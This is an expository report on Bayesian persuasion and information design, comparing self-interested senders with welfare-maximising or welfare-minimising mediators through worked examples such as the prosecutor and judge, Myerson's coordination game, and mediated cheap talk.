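# Bayesian persuasion and welfare-maximising information design: what changes when the designer of information seeks its own payoff or total welfare

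## What an information designer can and cannot choose

Information design is a branch of economic theory that studies how far one party, the designer, can influence the behaviour of others by deciding what they learn. The designer decides what people will know when they make their choices, but does not pay them, forbid any option or choose for them. Examples of designers include a regulator that decides how much a bank's stress test will reveal, a school that decides how coarsely to grade its students, and a navigation service that decides how much to tell drivers about traffic.

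*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists three ways to influence people: change their incentives, make some action easier for them, or change what they know. Mechanism design, the older field, takes as given who knows what and studies which rules of the game produce the best result, whereas information design takes the game as given and studies which distribution of knowledge does. Kamenica remarks that economists tend to call the subject "Bayesian persuasion" when there is a single receiver and the designer is one of the players, and "information design" when the designer is a social planner or when several receivers affect one another.

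In this report, a sender is a designer that seeks its own payoff, and a mediator is a designer studied for the highest or lowest total welfare it can bring about. Total welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, excluding any payoff to the designer. Some papers use "mediator" differently. In their survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) use it for a designer that knows no more than the players do, while Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, uses it for any go-between.

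### The game and the order of events

Every problem starts from a set of players, each with a list of possible actions. How well a player does depends on what everyone does and on the state, some fact that matters for payoffs and that the players do not fully know. For a depositor wondering whether to leave money in a bank, the actions are to stay or to run, and the state is whether the bank is solvent. All the players, and the designer too, begin with the same view of how likely each state is: the common prior. A player may also know something privately before the designer says anything, and this is the player's type. Events then unfold in a fixed order:

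1. The designer chooses an information structure, which is a rule that turns states and types into signals, and binds itself to that rule.
2. Chance draws the state.
3. Each player privately learns his or her type.
4. The players receive the signals that the rule produces.
5. Each player revises his or her beliefs by Bayes's rule and picks an action.
6. Payoffs follow.

The designer chooses what information to generate before the state is realised, and it cannot alter the result afterwards. This commitment assumption separates the theory from most earlier models of communication, in which an informed party learns the facts and then decides what to say. A regulator that could decide what to say after examining the banks would call them all sound to prevent runs, so depositors would have no reason to listen. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a test that some banks will fail, depositors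 have a reason to take the results seriously.

Commitment is a strong assumption, and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, defend it mainly by pointing to cases. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any patients. Schools fix grading policies, and a soft-drink maker that stages a public taste test lets customers see the outcome. Even when the sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper bound on its gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, using the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever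 the policymaker wants, while the firm reading the report cannot tell which. Full commitment is the case in which the bank is certain to publish the official report.

The designer can commit without ever knowing the state. A doctor who orders a diagnostic test chooses how accurately it will detect an illness without knowing whether the patient has it. Bergemann and Morris explicitly say that it matters only whether the signals can depend on the state. The model can also handle cases where no available test reveals everything, as may be true when a regulator examines a bank. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state as the result of the most revealing test the designer could run, so the designer chooses how much to blur that result.

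The designer cannot alter the payoffs, add or remove actions, or change how likely the states are. It can add to the information a player's type already contains, but it cannot remove any of it.

### Recommendations that players obey

The designer can send statistics, grades, rumours or any other message, either to everyone at once (a public signal) or to one player at a time (private signals). The revelation principle shows that the designer loses nothing by considering only recommendations that players want to follow. Suppose that, under some information structure, a player chooses the same action after two different messages. That action was the best choice after each message. If the designer merges the two messages and tells the player only "take this action", the player's expected gain from complying rather than taking any other action is a weighted average of two gains, neither of which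 was negative, so complying is still best. Repeating this for every message and every player leaves a rule that only recommends actions, and the players behave exactly as they did before.

Let $\theta$ stand for the state and $\psi(\theta)$ for its prior probability; let $t$ be the list of the players' types and $\pi(t\mid\theta)$ the probability of those types in that state. A decision rule $\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)$ gives the probability that the designer recommends the list of actions $a$ when the types are $t$ and the state is $\theta$. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, and use the subscript $-i$ for everybody except player $i$. The rule is obedient if, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

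$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((a_i,a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\psi(\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_{a_{-i},\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((a_i',a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\psi(\theta).$$

This condition means that players cannot expect to gain by departing from their recommendations if everyone else follows theirs. Each player judges this knowing their own type and what the recommendation reveals about the state and the other players' actions. Only the player's own action differs between the two sides of the inequality; the probabilities are the same because a player who disobeys has still heard the same recommendation and holds the same beliefs.

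*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) applies the condition to the depositor. The bank is solvent with probability $\tfrac12$. Staying gives the depositor a payoff of $y$, between 0 and 1, if the bank is solvent and $-1$ if it is insolvent, while running gives 0. Suppose the regulator always recommends staying when the bank is solvent, and does so with probability $p$ when it is insolvent. A depositor who is told to stay will obey if $\tfrac12 y-\tfrac12 p\ge 0$, or $p\le y$. With $y=0.9$, the regulator can recommend staying at nine in ten insolvent banks and depositors will still obey. If it recommended staying at all of them, the recommendation would carry no information, and depositors would rely on the prior and run.

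A decision rule that satisfies obedience is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris show that a designer able to condition its signals on the state and on every player's type can bring about a decision rule if, and only if, the rule is obedient. The result assumes that when a game has several equilibria, the players play the one the designer wants. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) describes this assumption as the usual approach in the field. When there is only one possible state, so that nobody is uncertain about payoffs, Bayes correlated equilibrium reduces to the correlated equilibrium that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

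### First the possible outcomes, then the choice

What the designer wants has played no part so far. To bring it in, let $v(a,\theta)$ be the value the designer places on actions $a$ in state $\theta$. Its expected payoff from a decision rule is

$$V(\sigma)=\sum_{a,\,t,\,\theta} v(a,\theta)\,\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\psi(\theta).$$

Bergemann and Morris solve such problems in two steps. They find every obedient decision rule, then pick the one with the largest $V(\sigma)$. In both the obedience conditions and the objective, $\sigma$ appears only as a probability multiplied by fixed numbers, so finding the best rule is a linear program, which standard methods can solve. For a single receiver, another option is concavification, a geometric method that works with the receiver's beliefs.

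The designer's objective $v$ does not appear in the obedience conditions. Players care about their own payoffs and what they learn from a recommendation. The designer's motives matter to them only through the rule it has announced, which they know. A selfish sender, a benevolent mediator and a malicious one therefore choose from the same set of outcomes if they face the same game and have the same access to information.

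In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson adapts a small game from Aumann that shows how much room this leaves the designer. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first. There is no hidden state, so a designer can only coordinate the players.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

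If the players choose independently, there are three equilibria: Top-Left, Bottom-Right, and one in which each player randomises evenly and expects 2.5. If they agree to let a coin toss decide between Top-Left and Bottom-Right, each expects 3. A designer that speaks to them separately can raise this to 3.33. It picks Top-Left, Bottom-Left or Bottom-Right with probability one third each and tells each player only which action to take. Player 1, on hearing "Bottom", thinks Left and Right equally likely, expects 2.5 from either action, and so has no reason to disobey. The designer means well, but it has to withhold information from player 1 for the scheme to work, because a player 1 who knew that player 2 was about to play Left would get 5 from Top and only 4 from Bottom.

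In this game the obedience conditions require only that neither Bottom-Left nor Top-Right be more likely than either Top-Left or Bottom-Right. This first step doesn't have to be repeated for each designer, and different designers can now choose among the distributions that meet the requirement.

A benevolent mediator maximises the probability of Bottom-Left, which is worth 8 in total, while Top-Left and Bottom-Right are worth 6 each. The requirement caps that probability at one third. The result is Myerson's scheme, with total welfare of 6.67. A malicious mediator maximises the probability of Top-Right, where both players get nothing. The same cap applies, and total welfare falls to 4, or 2 for each player. Each player would be better off in the evenly randomised equilibrium with no mediator, but neither can gain by ignoring the advice while the other follows it. A sender that is indifferent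 to the players' welfare and earns 1 whenever they end up in Bottom-Left or Top-Right does best by making all four cells equally likely. It then earns one half on average, and the players get a total of 5. Under this scheme, neither player learns anything from their private recommendation about what the other will do.

### Whose payoff, and who knows what

The designer's aim determines which outcome it chooses from the attainable set, and the set itself depends on what the designer knows. If the designer has to ask players for their private types, it must ensure that they cannot gain by misreporting, by disobeying its recommendations, or by doing both. If it cannot ask, it has to tell each player what every possible type of that player should do, which reveals more and creates more ways to disobey. In Bergemann and Morris's example with one firm and three levels of investment, the set of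 attainable outcomes becomes strictly smaller at each of these stages. The set also shrinks when players have more information of their own, because better-informed players are harder to persuade.

Models of designers who have no information of their own to reveal predate Bayesian persuasion. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) revisits a problem that Roger Myerson formulated in 1982, in which a principal deals with agents whose types and actions it cannot observe. The principal can ask each agent for a confidential report and reply with a confidential recommendation, and Forges and colleagues (2024) recall that no more elaborate system of communication would serve it better. Myerson's general formulation also lets the principal control some outcomes directly. When it controls none, a case Myerson calls communication in games, the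 designer can only pass on and correlate what the players already know. In many-player information design, the designer's signals can also depend on facts that the players lack even when they pool what they know.

These literatures can be arranged by the designer's aim and by its access to information.

| Designer's aim | Signals can depend on facts the players lack even jointly | Signals depend at most on what the players jointly know |
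|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | One-receiver persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow); many-player information design by a sender | Communication in games run by a self-interested principal (Gan and colleagues) |
| Highest total welfare | Many-player information design by a benevolent planner | Communication in games run for the players' benefit (Myerson); best case in Fujii |
| Lowest total welfare | Worst case over everything the players might learn (Bergemann and Morris) | Worst case in Fujii |

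*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) models a benevolent designer who tries to maximise expected welfare. Each agent decides whether to cooperate, and the designer can influence these decisions only through the agents' beliefs.

A mediator that has heard every player's type knows more than any one player and can use that knowledge, but it has no informational advantage over all of them together. The designer in the one-receiver model need not be selfish, because, as Kamenica notes, the sender's payoff function can also represent social welfare. That interpretation moves the problem down a row in the table but doesn't change the mathematics.

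Fujii draws the line between the two research traditions differently, describing the sender in Bayesian persuasion as having "an informational advantage over the receivers" and pursuing its own payoff. In Fujii's own games, the players hold the private information, and the go-between aims to "either minimize or maximize social welfare". This is a fair description of the two bodies of work, but they differ in both the designer's aim and its access to information. They sit at the top left and lower right of the table, so if their outcomes differ, comparing them cannot show whether the aim or the information made the difference. Isolating the effect of the aim requires a comparison within a column, where the game and the access to information stay the same and only $v$ changes.

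### Why study a mediator that lowers welfare

One reason to analyse a designer that wants the players to do as badly as possible is that a real designer might be hostile. Fujii calls such designers "malicious mediators". The analysis then shows how much damage advice alone can do to players who follow it only when it suits them. In the game above, the malicious mediator could lower total welfare to 4 but not to zero, because players who expected to land in Top-Right too often would stop following its advice.

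The lowest total welfare is also worth knowing when no designer is trying to bring it about. Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal designer, who exists and chooses, from a metaphorical one, whom an analyst invents as a tool. An analyst studying a market or an election seldom knows what information the participants have. But the set of Bayes correlated equilibria contains every outcome that could arise from any information they might have beyond what the model already specifies. Total welfare is therefore at least as high as the lowest value in that set, whatever extra information the players have and whichever equilibrium they play. The highest value is not guaranteed in this way, because reaching it requires both the right information and players who coordinate on the right equilibrium.

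Bergemann and Morris say that their own applications have mostly been metaphorical. One application is to find the information that would make an economy's total output vary the most. Nobody wants that outcome, but it bounds how volatile the economy can be. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) treats a seller's revenue similarly. Even if no real party chooses the information that minimises revenue, the minimum is what the seller can count on regardless of what the buyers know. Read this way, the theory also no longer needs its most contestable assumption, that the designer keeps its promises, because the designer is imaginary. It still assumes a common prior and players who reason by Bayes's rule and choose their best responses.

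Computer scientists and game theorists usually report such best and worst cases as ratios. Let $W(\sigma)$ be expected total welfare under the decision rule $\sigma$, and let $W^{*}$ be the expected total welfare if someone who knew all the types could simply order the best combination of actions in every case. For a given set of equilibria,

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\text{lowest } W(\sigma) \text{ in the set}}{W^{*}},\qquad \text{price of stability}=\frac{\text{highest } W(\sigma) \text{ in the set}}{W^{*}}.$$

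These definitions are essentially those of Fujii, who traces them to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) and Anshelevich and colleagues (2008). Both ratios lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For costs, such as travel time, the ratios divide equilibrium cost by the lowest possible cost, so both are at least 1 and lower is better. The benchmark $W^{*}$ does not require obedience, so a price of stability below 1 measures what the players lose because a well-meaning mediator can only advise them.

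In Myerson's game the benchmark is 8, the total payoff in Bottom-Left. Without a mediator, the worst equilibrium gives a total of 5 and the best gives 6, so the price of anarchy is 5/8 and the price of stability is 3/4. When a mediator can make private recommendations, the price of anarchy drops to 1/2 and the price of stability rises to 5/6. Fujii notes that a wider set of equilibria generally lowers the price of anarchy and raises the price of stability. A sender that uses the same recommendations for its own ends must leave total welfare between 1/2 and 5/6 of the benchmark. The sender that earned 1 in Bottom-Left or Top-Right leaves the players at 5/8. A sender that earned 1 only in Top-Left would be just as self-interested but would leave them at 3/4.

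## A prosecutor and a judge: one receiver

In the opening example of Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, the single receiver is a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. Her payoff is 1 if she convicts a guilty defendant or acquits an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. The sender is a prosecutor, whose payoff is 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whatever the truth. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He must report the full result.

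If he doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can do better with an investigation that has two possible results, $g$ and $i$. The result is always $g$ if the defendant is guilty, but if the defendant is innocent, it is $i$ with probability 4/7 and $g$ with probability 3/7.

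Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The result is $g$ for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees $g$ thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so convicting is as good as acquitting. She convicts 60 defendants even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could. Half of those convictions are wrong, but acquitting everyone with a $g$ would be no better, since it would free 30 guilty people instead of convicting 30 innocent ones.

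### Beliefs that average to the prior

A result of the investigation moves the judge from her prior belief to a new one, her posterior. Write $\mu$ for the probability she assigns to guilt. Under the prosecutor's investigation, $\mu$ falls to 0 with probability 0.4 and rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6, and

$$0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3.$$

If the judge reasons by Bayes's rule, her average posterior equals her prior. If she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior. They prove that this is the only restriction, because some investigation exists to produce each such distribution. The prosecutor can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors directly, before working out which investigation produces it.

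Once he has chosen the beliefs, a formula gives the investigation. If result $s$ is to leave the judge with belief $\mu_s$ and to occur with overall probability $\tau_s$, then in state $\omega$ it must occur with probability

$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior. For an innocent defendant and the result $g$, this is $0.5\times0.6/0.7=3/7$, the figure above.

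To find the best spread of beliefs, let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the prosecutor's payoff when the judge holds belief $\mu$ and acts on it. This payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If the prosecutor splits the judge's belief between two points, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the graph of $\hat v$ at those points. He therefore wants the line that is highest at the prior. The line joining the graph at $\mu=0$ and $\mu=0.5$ has height $2\mu$, which is 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other pair of points does better.

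Doing this for every possible prior traces out the concavification of $\hat v$, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below it. Here the concavification equals $2\mu$ up to 0.5 and 1 above that. Its value at the prior is the most the sender can get, so he gains from persuasion exactly when that value exceeds $\hat v$ at the prior. The prosecutor gains at any prior between 0 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor has no reason to investigate.

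The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who belonged to a group of economists that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained from 1966 to 1968. They worried that American negotiating strategy might give away facts about the American arsenal, and they modelled the problem as a repeated game in which only one side knows which game it is playing. One can read the answer off a graph only when there are two or three states. The method fails when several receivers care about one another's actions and get private signals, because a receiver's belief about the state no longer determines what she does.

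### Why the judge is indifferent when she convicts

Suppose the result $g$ left the judge strictly preferring to convict. The prosecutor could let a few more innocent defendants produce $g$, and she would still convict. Convictions would rise, so the original investigation was not his best. His best investigation therefore leaves her indifferent after $g$, so that one more innocent defendant producing it would lead her to acquit.

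The solution assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. If she acquitted when indifferent, he could do almost as well by having innocent defendants produce $g$ with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.43). She would then put the probability of guilt at 50.5% after a $g$, strictly prefer to convict, and convict in 59.4% of cases rather than 60%.

When the judge acquits, by contrast, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If some guilty defendants produced the result $i$, the prosecutor could redesign the investigation so that they produced $g$ instead, which would add convictions and strengthen the case against everyone with a $g$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least in every state, she is certain that it is right. They also explain why the prosecutor, under his best investigation, never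 wants to investigate further once he sees the result. After $g$ he already has his conviction, and after $i$ nothing can change the judge's mind.

### The same courtroom under other aims

Now suppose someone other than the prosecutor chooses the investigation. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge convicts a guilty defendant and $b$ the probability that she convicts an innocent one. She obeys a recommendation to convict if $0.3a\ge0.7b$, or equivalently $b\le\tfrac37a$, and in that case she also obeys a recommendation to acquit. The attainable pairs $(a,b)$ therefore form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,\tfrac37)$. The prosecutor's payoff is $0.3a+0.7b$, and the judge's is $0.7+0.3a-0.7b$.

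| Investigation | $a$ | $b$ | Prosecutor's payoff | Judge's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Prosecutor's best | 1 | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If the prosecutor is the designer, total welfare is the judge's payoff alone, because she is the only player who acts. Her payoff is highest under full disclosure, at 1, and cannot fall below 0.7, even if the designer wants her to err as often as possible. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor gives her exactly 0.7. She learns a good deal from it and convicts every guilty defendant, but she is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

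Now suppose that a third party, say a legislature, writes the rules of investigation and counts the prosecutor's payoff as well as the judge's. The sum of the two is

$$(0.3a+0.7b)+(0.7+0.3a-0.7b)=0.6a+0.7.$$

The chance of convicting the innocent has dropped out. Each wrongful conviction gives the prosecutor 1 and costs the judge 1, so the sum does not register it at all. A legislature that maximises the sum wants every guilty defendant convicted and is indifferent between full disclosure, the prosecutor's investigation and everything in between. The lowest sum, 0.7, comes from no disclosure. (The defendants' own payoffs appear nowhere in this calculation. If they did, the 30 innocent people in every hundred whom the judge convicts would count against the prosecutor's scheme.)

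The tie depends on equal weights. Give the prosecutor's payoff weight $w$ and the judge's $1-w$. The weighted sum is

$$0.3a+0.7(2w-1)b+0.7(1-w).$$

Setting $a=1$ is best for every $w$, and the best $b$ depends on the sign of $2w-1$. If $w$ is below one half, $b$ should be 0, which gives full disclosure. If $w$ is above one half, $b$ should be as large as the judge will tolerate, so the legislature chooses what the prosecutor would have chosen for himself. The legislature's preferred investigation therefore jumps from one corner of the triangle to the other at $w=1/2$.

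A change of units has the same effect as a change of weights. Suppose we score a just verdict as 2 for the judge instead of 1. Doubling all her payoffs changes none of her choices, so the triangle stays where it is. But the sum becomes $0.9a-0.7b+1.4$, which only full disclosure maximises. If we double the prosecutor's payoff instead, the sum becomes $0.9a+0.7b+0.7$, which his own investigation maximises. Neither player's behaviour could reveal which scale is correct. A claim that some information structure maximises total welfare therefore depends on a judgement about how much one person's payoff counts against another's, and in this example that judgement determines which structure is best.

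### What carries over to other cases

A single receiver who reasons by Bayes's rule never loses, on average, by getting information, because she could always ignore it and act as she would have without it. The judge's payoff as a function of her belief is the larger of $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. Its graph is V-shaped, so spreading her beliefs around the prior can raise her average payoff but never lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms real receivers, limited rationality may be part of the reason.

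A designer who shares the receiver's aims therefore can't do better than to disclose everything, because the receiver then picks the best action in every state. Disclosing less may be equally good, since the designer doesn't need to distinguish between states in which the receiver would take the same action. With several receivers, full disclosure may not be optimal, as in Myerson's two-player game.

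A sender whose preferences are closer to the receiver's sometimes tells her less, because she needs less convincing. Suppose the judge thinks a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only if guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best investigation then leaves her believing that the probability of guilt is either 0% or 90%. She convicts a third of all defendants, and only one in 21 of the innocent. If she instead convicts at 40%, her preferences are closer to his, and his best investigation is less informative. She then convicts three quarters of all defendants, including nine in 14 of the innocent. If she were willing to convict at 30%, he would tell her nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender is always at least as well off when preferences are closer, but the amount of information he provides can rise or fall.

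Their lobbying example goes the other way. A politician wants to set a policy equal to the socially best level $\omega$. A lobbyist pays for a study and wants the policy to equal $\alpha\omega+(1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is an extreme position and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the lobbyist's wishes follow the facts. Both suffer a loss equal to the squared distance from their ideal. The politician sets policy at her expected value of $\omega$, and the lobbyist's expected payoff then works out as

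$$\text{constant}+(2\alpha-1)\,\big(\mathrm{E}_\mu[\omega]\big)^2,$$

where the constant covers every term whose average no study can change. A more informative study spreads out the politician's estimates, which raises the average of their squares. So if $\alpha$ is above one half the lobbyist pays for a study that reveals everything, and if it is below one half he pays for none. The extreme position $\omega^*$ makes no difference, however extreme it is. The lobbyist suffers from it, but he suffers equally whatever the study finds. In this model nobody commissions a slanted study, and Kamenica and Gentzkow take the fact that industries seem to do so as a sign that the audience is not fully rational, that the lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs are different from these.

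The courtroom arithmetic also applies to a model by Edward Lazear that Kamenica describes, in which police decide how predictably to patrol a road and want drivers to speed on as few miles as possible. In an example with 30 officers and 100 miles of road, each officer patrols one mile, and drivers dislike the fine twice as much as they enjoy speeding. A driver therefore slows down wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least one half. If the police patrol at random, that chance is 0.3 everywhere and drivers speed everywhere. If they always patrol the same 30 miles, drivers slow down on those 30. If they announce 60 miles and patrol a random half of them each day, drivers slow down on all 60. This plan works the same way as the prosecutor's investigation and leaves drivers no better off than random patrols would, though here the sender may well be acting for the public.

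### Weights and the limits of what information can achieve

Varying the weights has a more general use. Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, study populations whose members differ in some characteristic, their type, and an observer who forms beliefs about those types from scores, ratings or recommendations. Each person's welfare depends on their own type and on the observer's beliefs. Doval and Smolin therefore compare the payoffs of different types of people, rather than those of a sender and a receiver. They ask which combinations of average welfare levels, one for each type, an information policy can produce.

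The interesting combinations lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other policy would make every type better off. Because a designer can randomise between any two policies, the set of attainable combinations has no dents in it, and each point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the types' welfare. Let $\lambda(\theta)$ be the weight on type $\theta$, $\mu_0(\theta)$ that type's share of the population and $w(\mu,\theta)$ its welfare when the observer holds belief $\mu$. Doval and Smolin show that one can recover the whole frontier by solving ordinary persuasion problems, one for each set of weights, for an imaginary sender whose payoff at belief $\mu$ is

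$$\hat v_\lambda(\mu)=\sum_\theta \lambda(\theta)\,\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\mu_0(\theta)}\,w(\mu,\theta).$$

The fraction in the middle is there because people of a given type are more common among those who produce signals pointing to that type than in the population. If a signal doubles the observer's belief that someone is of type $\theta$, type $\theta$ is twice as common among those who produced the signal as in the population.

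One of their examples has the same prior as the courtroom, with 30% of consumers of type B and 70% of type A. Consumers dislike having a third party know their type, and each loses $(\mu-\tfrac12)^2$, where $\mu$ is the third party's belief that the consumer is of type B. With no disclosure everybody loses 0.04, and with full disclosure everybody loses 0.25. If all the weight is on type B, the imaginary sender's payoff is $-\tfrac{\mu}{0.3}(\mu-\tfrac12)^2$. This is zero at beliefs 0 and 0.5 and negative everywhere else, so the best policy splits the prior between those two beliefs, as the prosecutor's investigation does. It exposes four in seven of the A's and pools the rest with an equal number of B's. The B's lose nothing, while the A's lose 1/7 on average. If all the weight is on type A, or each type is weighted by its share of the population, the best policy is to disclose nothing.

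Disclosing some information can make every type better off than disclosing none only if the imaginary sender would want to disclose something under every set of weights. In the consumer example, he would want to disclose nothing under some sets of weights, so any disclosure hurts at least one type.

The frontier matters most when policies tie on a weighted sum. In the courtroom, equal weights leave a whole edge of the triangle tied, from full disclosure, which gives the prosecutor 0.3 and the judge 1, to the prosecutor's investigation, which gives them 0.6 and 0.7. Doval and Smolin find similar ties in an example of an online marketplace, where policies with the same weighted sum divide it differently among the consumers. They note that a planner may want to choose among such policies by another standard, such as fairness or the outcome of bargaining. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises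 the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If no agreement in the courtroom means no disclosure, the solution is full disclosure, with a product of $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. The product falls along the edge to $0.6\times0=0$ under the prosecutor's investigation. Doubling one party's payoffs doubles every product, so this solution, unlike one based on the sum, does not depend on the units.

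### When the prosecutor cannot commit

The prosecutor gets his 60% because he cannot tamper with the result, but many real senders can. Suppose he privately learns whether the defendant is guilty and may then say whatever he likes, at no cost and with no risk of exposure, which economists call cheap talk. He will always choose the message most likely to bring a conviction, so every message he actually sends must have the same probability of conviction. If that probability were above zero, the judge would have to think guilt at least 50% likely after every message, but her beliefs must average 0.3. She therefore acquits everyone, and the prosecutor's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. The judge's payoff stays at 0.7 because she gained nothing from his power to commit.

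The prosecutor need not commit to disclosing every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a variant in which he chooses the investigation publicly, sees the result alone, and may withhold it but not fake it. The possible outcomes do not change, because a judge who knows what the prosecutor was looking for can treat silence as bad news for the prosecution. The prosecutor does need a way to make his evidence verifiable.

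If he has none, he might use a go-between. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, analyse one that commits to a rule for turning the sender's reports into messages to the receiver but cannot check whether the reports are true. They call it a mediator, although it serves the sender and not total welfare. The mediator could be a platform, a trade association or a piece of software. They assume that the sender's payoff, like the prosecutor's, depends only on what the receiver does and not on the state.

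In the courtroom such a go-between achieves nothing. The prosecutor would submit whichever report made conviction more likely, so he reports truthfully only if guilty and innocent defendants face the same chance of conviction, $a=b$. Given the judge's condition, $b\le\tfrac37a$, both chances must then be zero.

It can help when the sender would find some beliefs too favourable to one side of his case. Corrao and Dai give the example of a seller whose software suits either two general users or one specialist, and only the seller knows which. The software costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to buyers it suits and nothing to others, so people buy if they think the chance that it suits them is at least 1/3. If buyers think it very likely to be for general users, only the two general users buy. If they are unsure, all three buy. If they think it very likely to be for specialists, only the specialist buys.

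Let the prior probability that it is for specialists be 0.2. With cheap talk the seller can count on two sales at most. If a platform could verify the facts, it could leave buyers at a belief of 0 with probability 0.4 and of one third with probability 0.6, and the seller would average 2.6 sales. A platform that has to rely on the seller's word cannot copy this, because the seller would always submit the report that was more likely to bring in the third buyer. But it can adopt the following rule:

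- If the seller reports that the software is for specialists, the platform announces "could suit either" with probability 2/3 and "specialists only" with probability 1/3.
- If the seller reports that it is for general users, the platform announces "general users only" with probability 2/3 and "could suit either" with probability 1/3.

Either report brings $2\tfrac13$ sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. After "could suit either", buyers put the chance that the software is for specialists at exactly one third, and all three buy. The seller loses two sales each time the platform announces "specialists only", and would rather it never did. But without that announcement, the seller would always gain by claiming to serve specialists. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2024) describe the other half of the mechanism: by garbling what the sender reports, a go-between lets the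 sender influence the receiver without pushing the receiver's beliefs to extremes.

The buyers also benefit, with a combined surplus of about 1.02, compared with 0.93 both with no information and under the seller's best verified policy. Some cheap-talk equilibria would give them slightly more at this prior, but Corrao and Dai show that when the prior is below 1/6, the platform's rule gives buyers more than any cheap-talk equilibrium does.

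The general condition for truthful reporting is that the sender's payoff $v$ must be uncorrelated with the receiver's belief $\mu$, so $\mathrm{E}[(\mu-p)\,v]=0$, where $p$ is the prior. If the payoff tended to be higher when the belief was higher, the sender would always submit the report that makes high beliefs likely. The prosecutor's 60% scheme violates this condition because the covariance is $0.6\times(0.5-0.3)\times1=0.12$. Cheap talk must meet a stricter condition, that the sender's payoff be the same after every message.

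From this Corrao and Dai derive that a go-between who doesn't verify reports can match the payoff from full commitment only where cheap talk already does. If the sender's payoff varies across messages in a mediated scheme, a sender with full commitment could make the messages with above-average payoffs slightly more frequent and those with below-average payoffs slightly less frequent. Because payoffs and beliefs are uncorrelated in the mediated scheme, this change keeps the average belief at the prior, so full commitment allows it. It also raises the average payoff, so the original scheme gave the sender less than commitment can achieve. The proof relies on the assumption that the sender wants the same thing in every state. Corrao and Dai give an example in which the sender's wishes vary with the state and the result fails.

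Other go-betweens have interests or information of their own. In *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020), the sender can still commit to an information structure, but a mediator can blur its signals before they reach the receiver. The sender never gains from this, since he could have done any useful blurring himself. The receiver may gain, but because blurring adds no information, she does so only when the sender reveals more in anticipation of the mediator's interference.

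Murra-Anton and Serrano (2025), in *Mediated (anti)persuasive communication*, find that an intermediary's private information raises the receiver's payoff only if it is accurate enough, and that private information does not help her if the sender passes it on. If the investigation stayed the same, even slight further evidence would help a judge who is exactly indifferent when she convicts, but a prosecutor who expects her to get that evidence will design a different investigation.

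*Mediated Cheap Talk Design* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies two senders who both know the state and cannot commit. A trusted mediator collects their reports and recommends an action to the receiver. The paper characterises the outcomes this arrangement can support, gives a fast algorithm for finding the one the senders like best, and shows that a simple mechanism achieves the receiver's best equilibrium.

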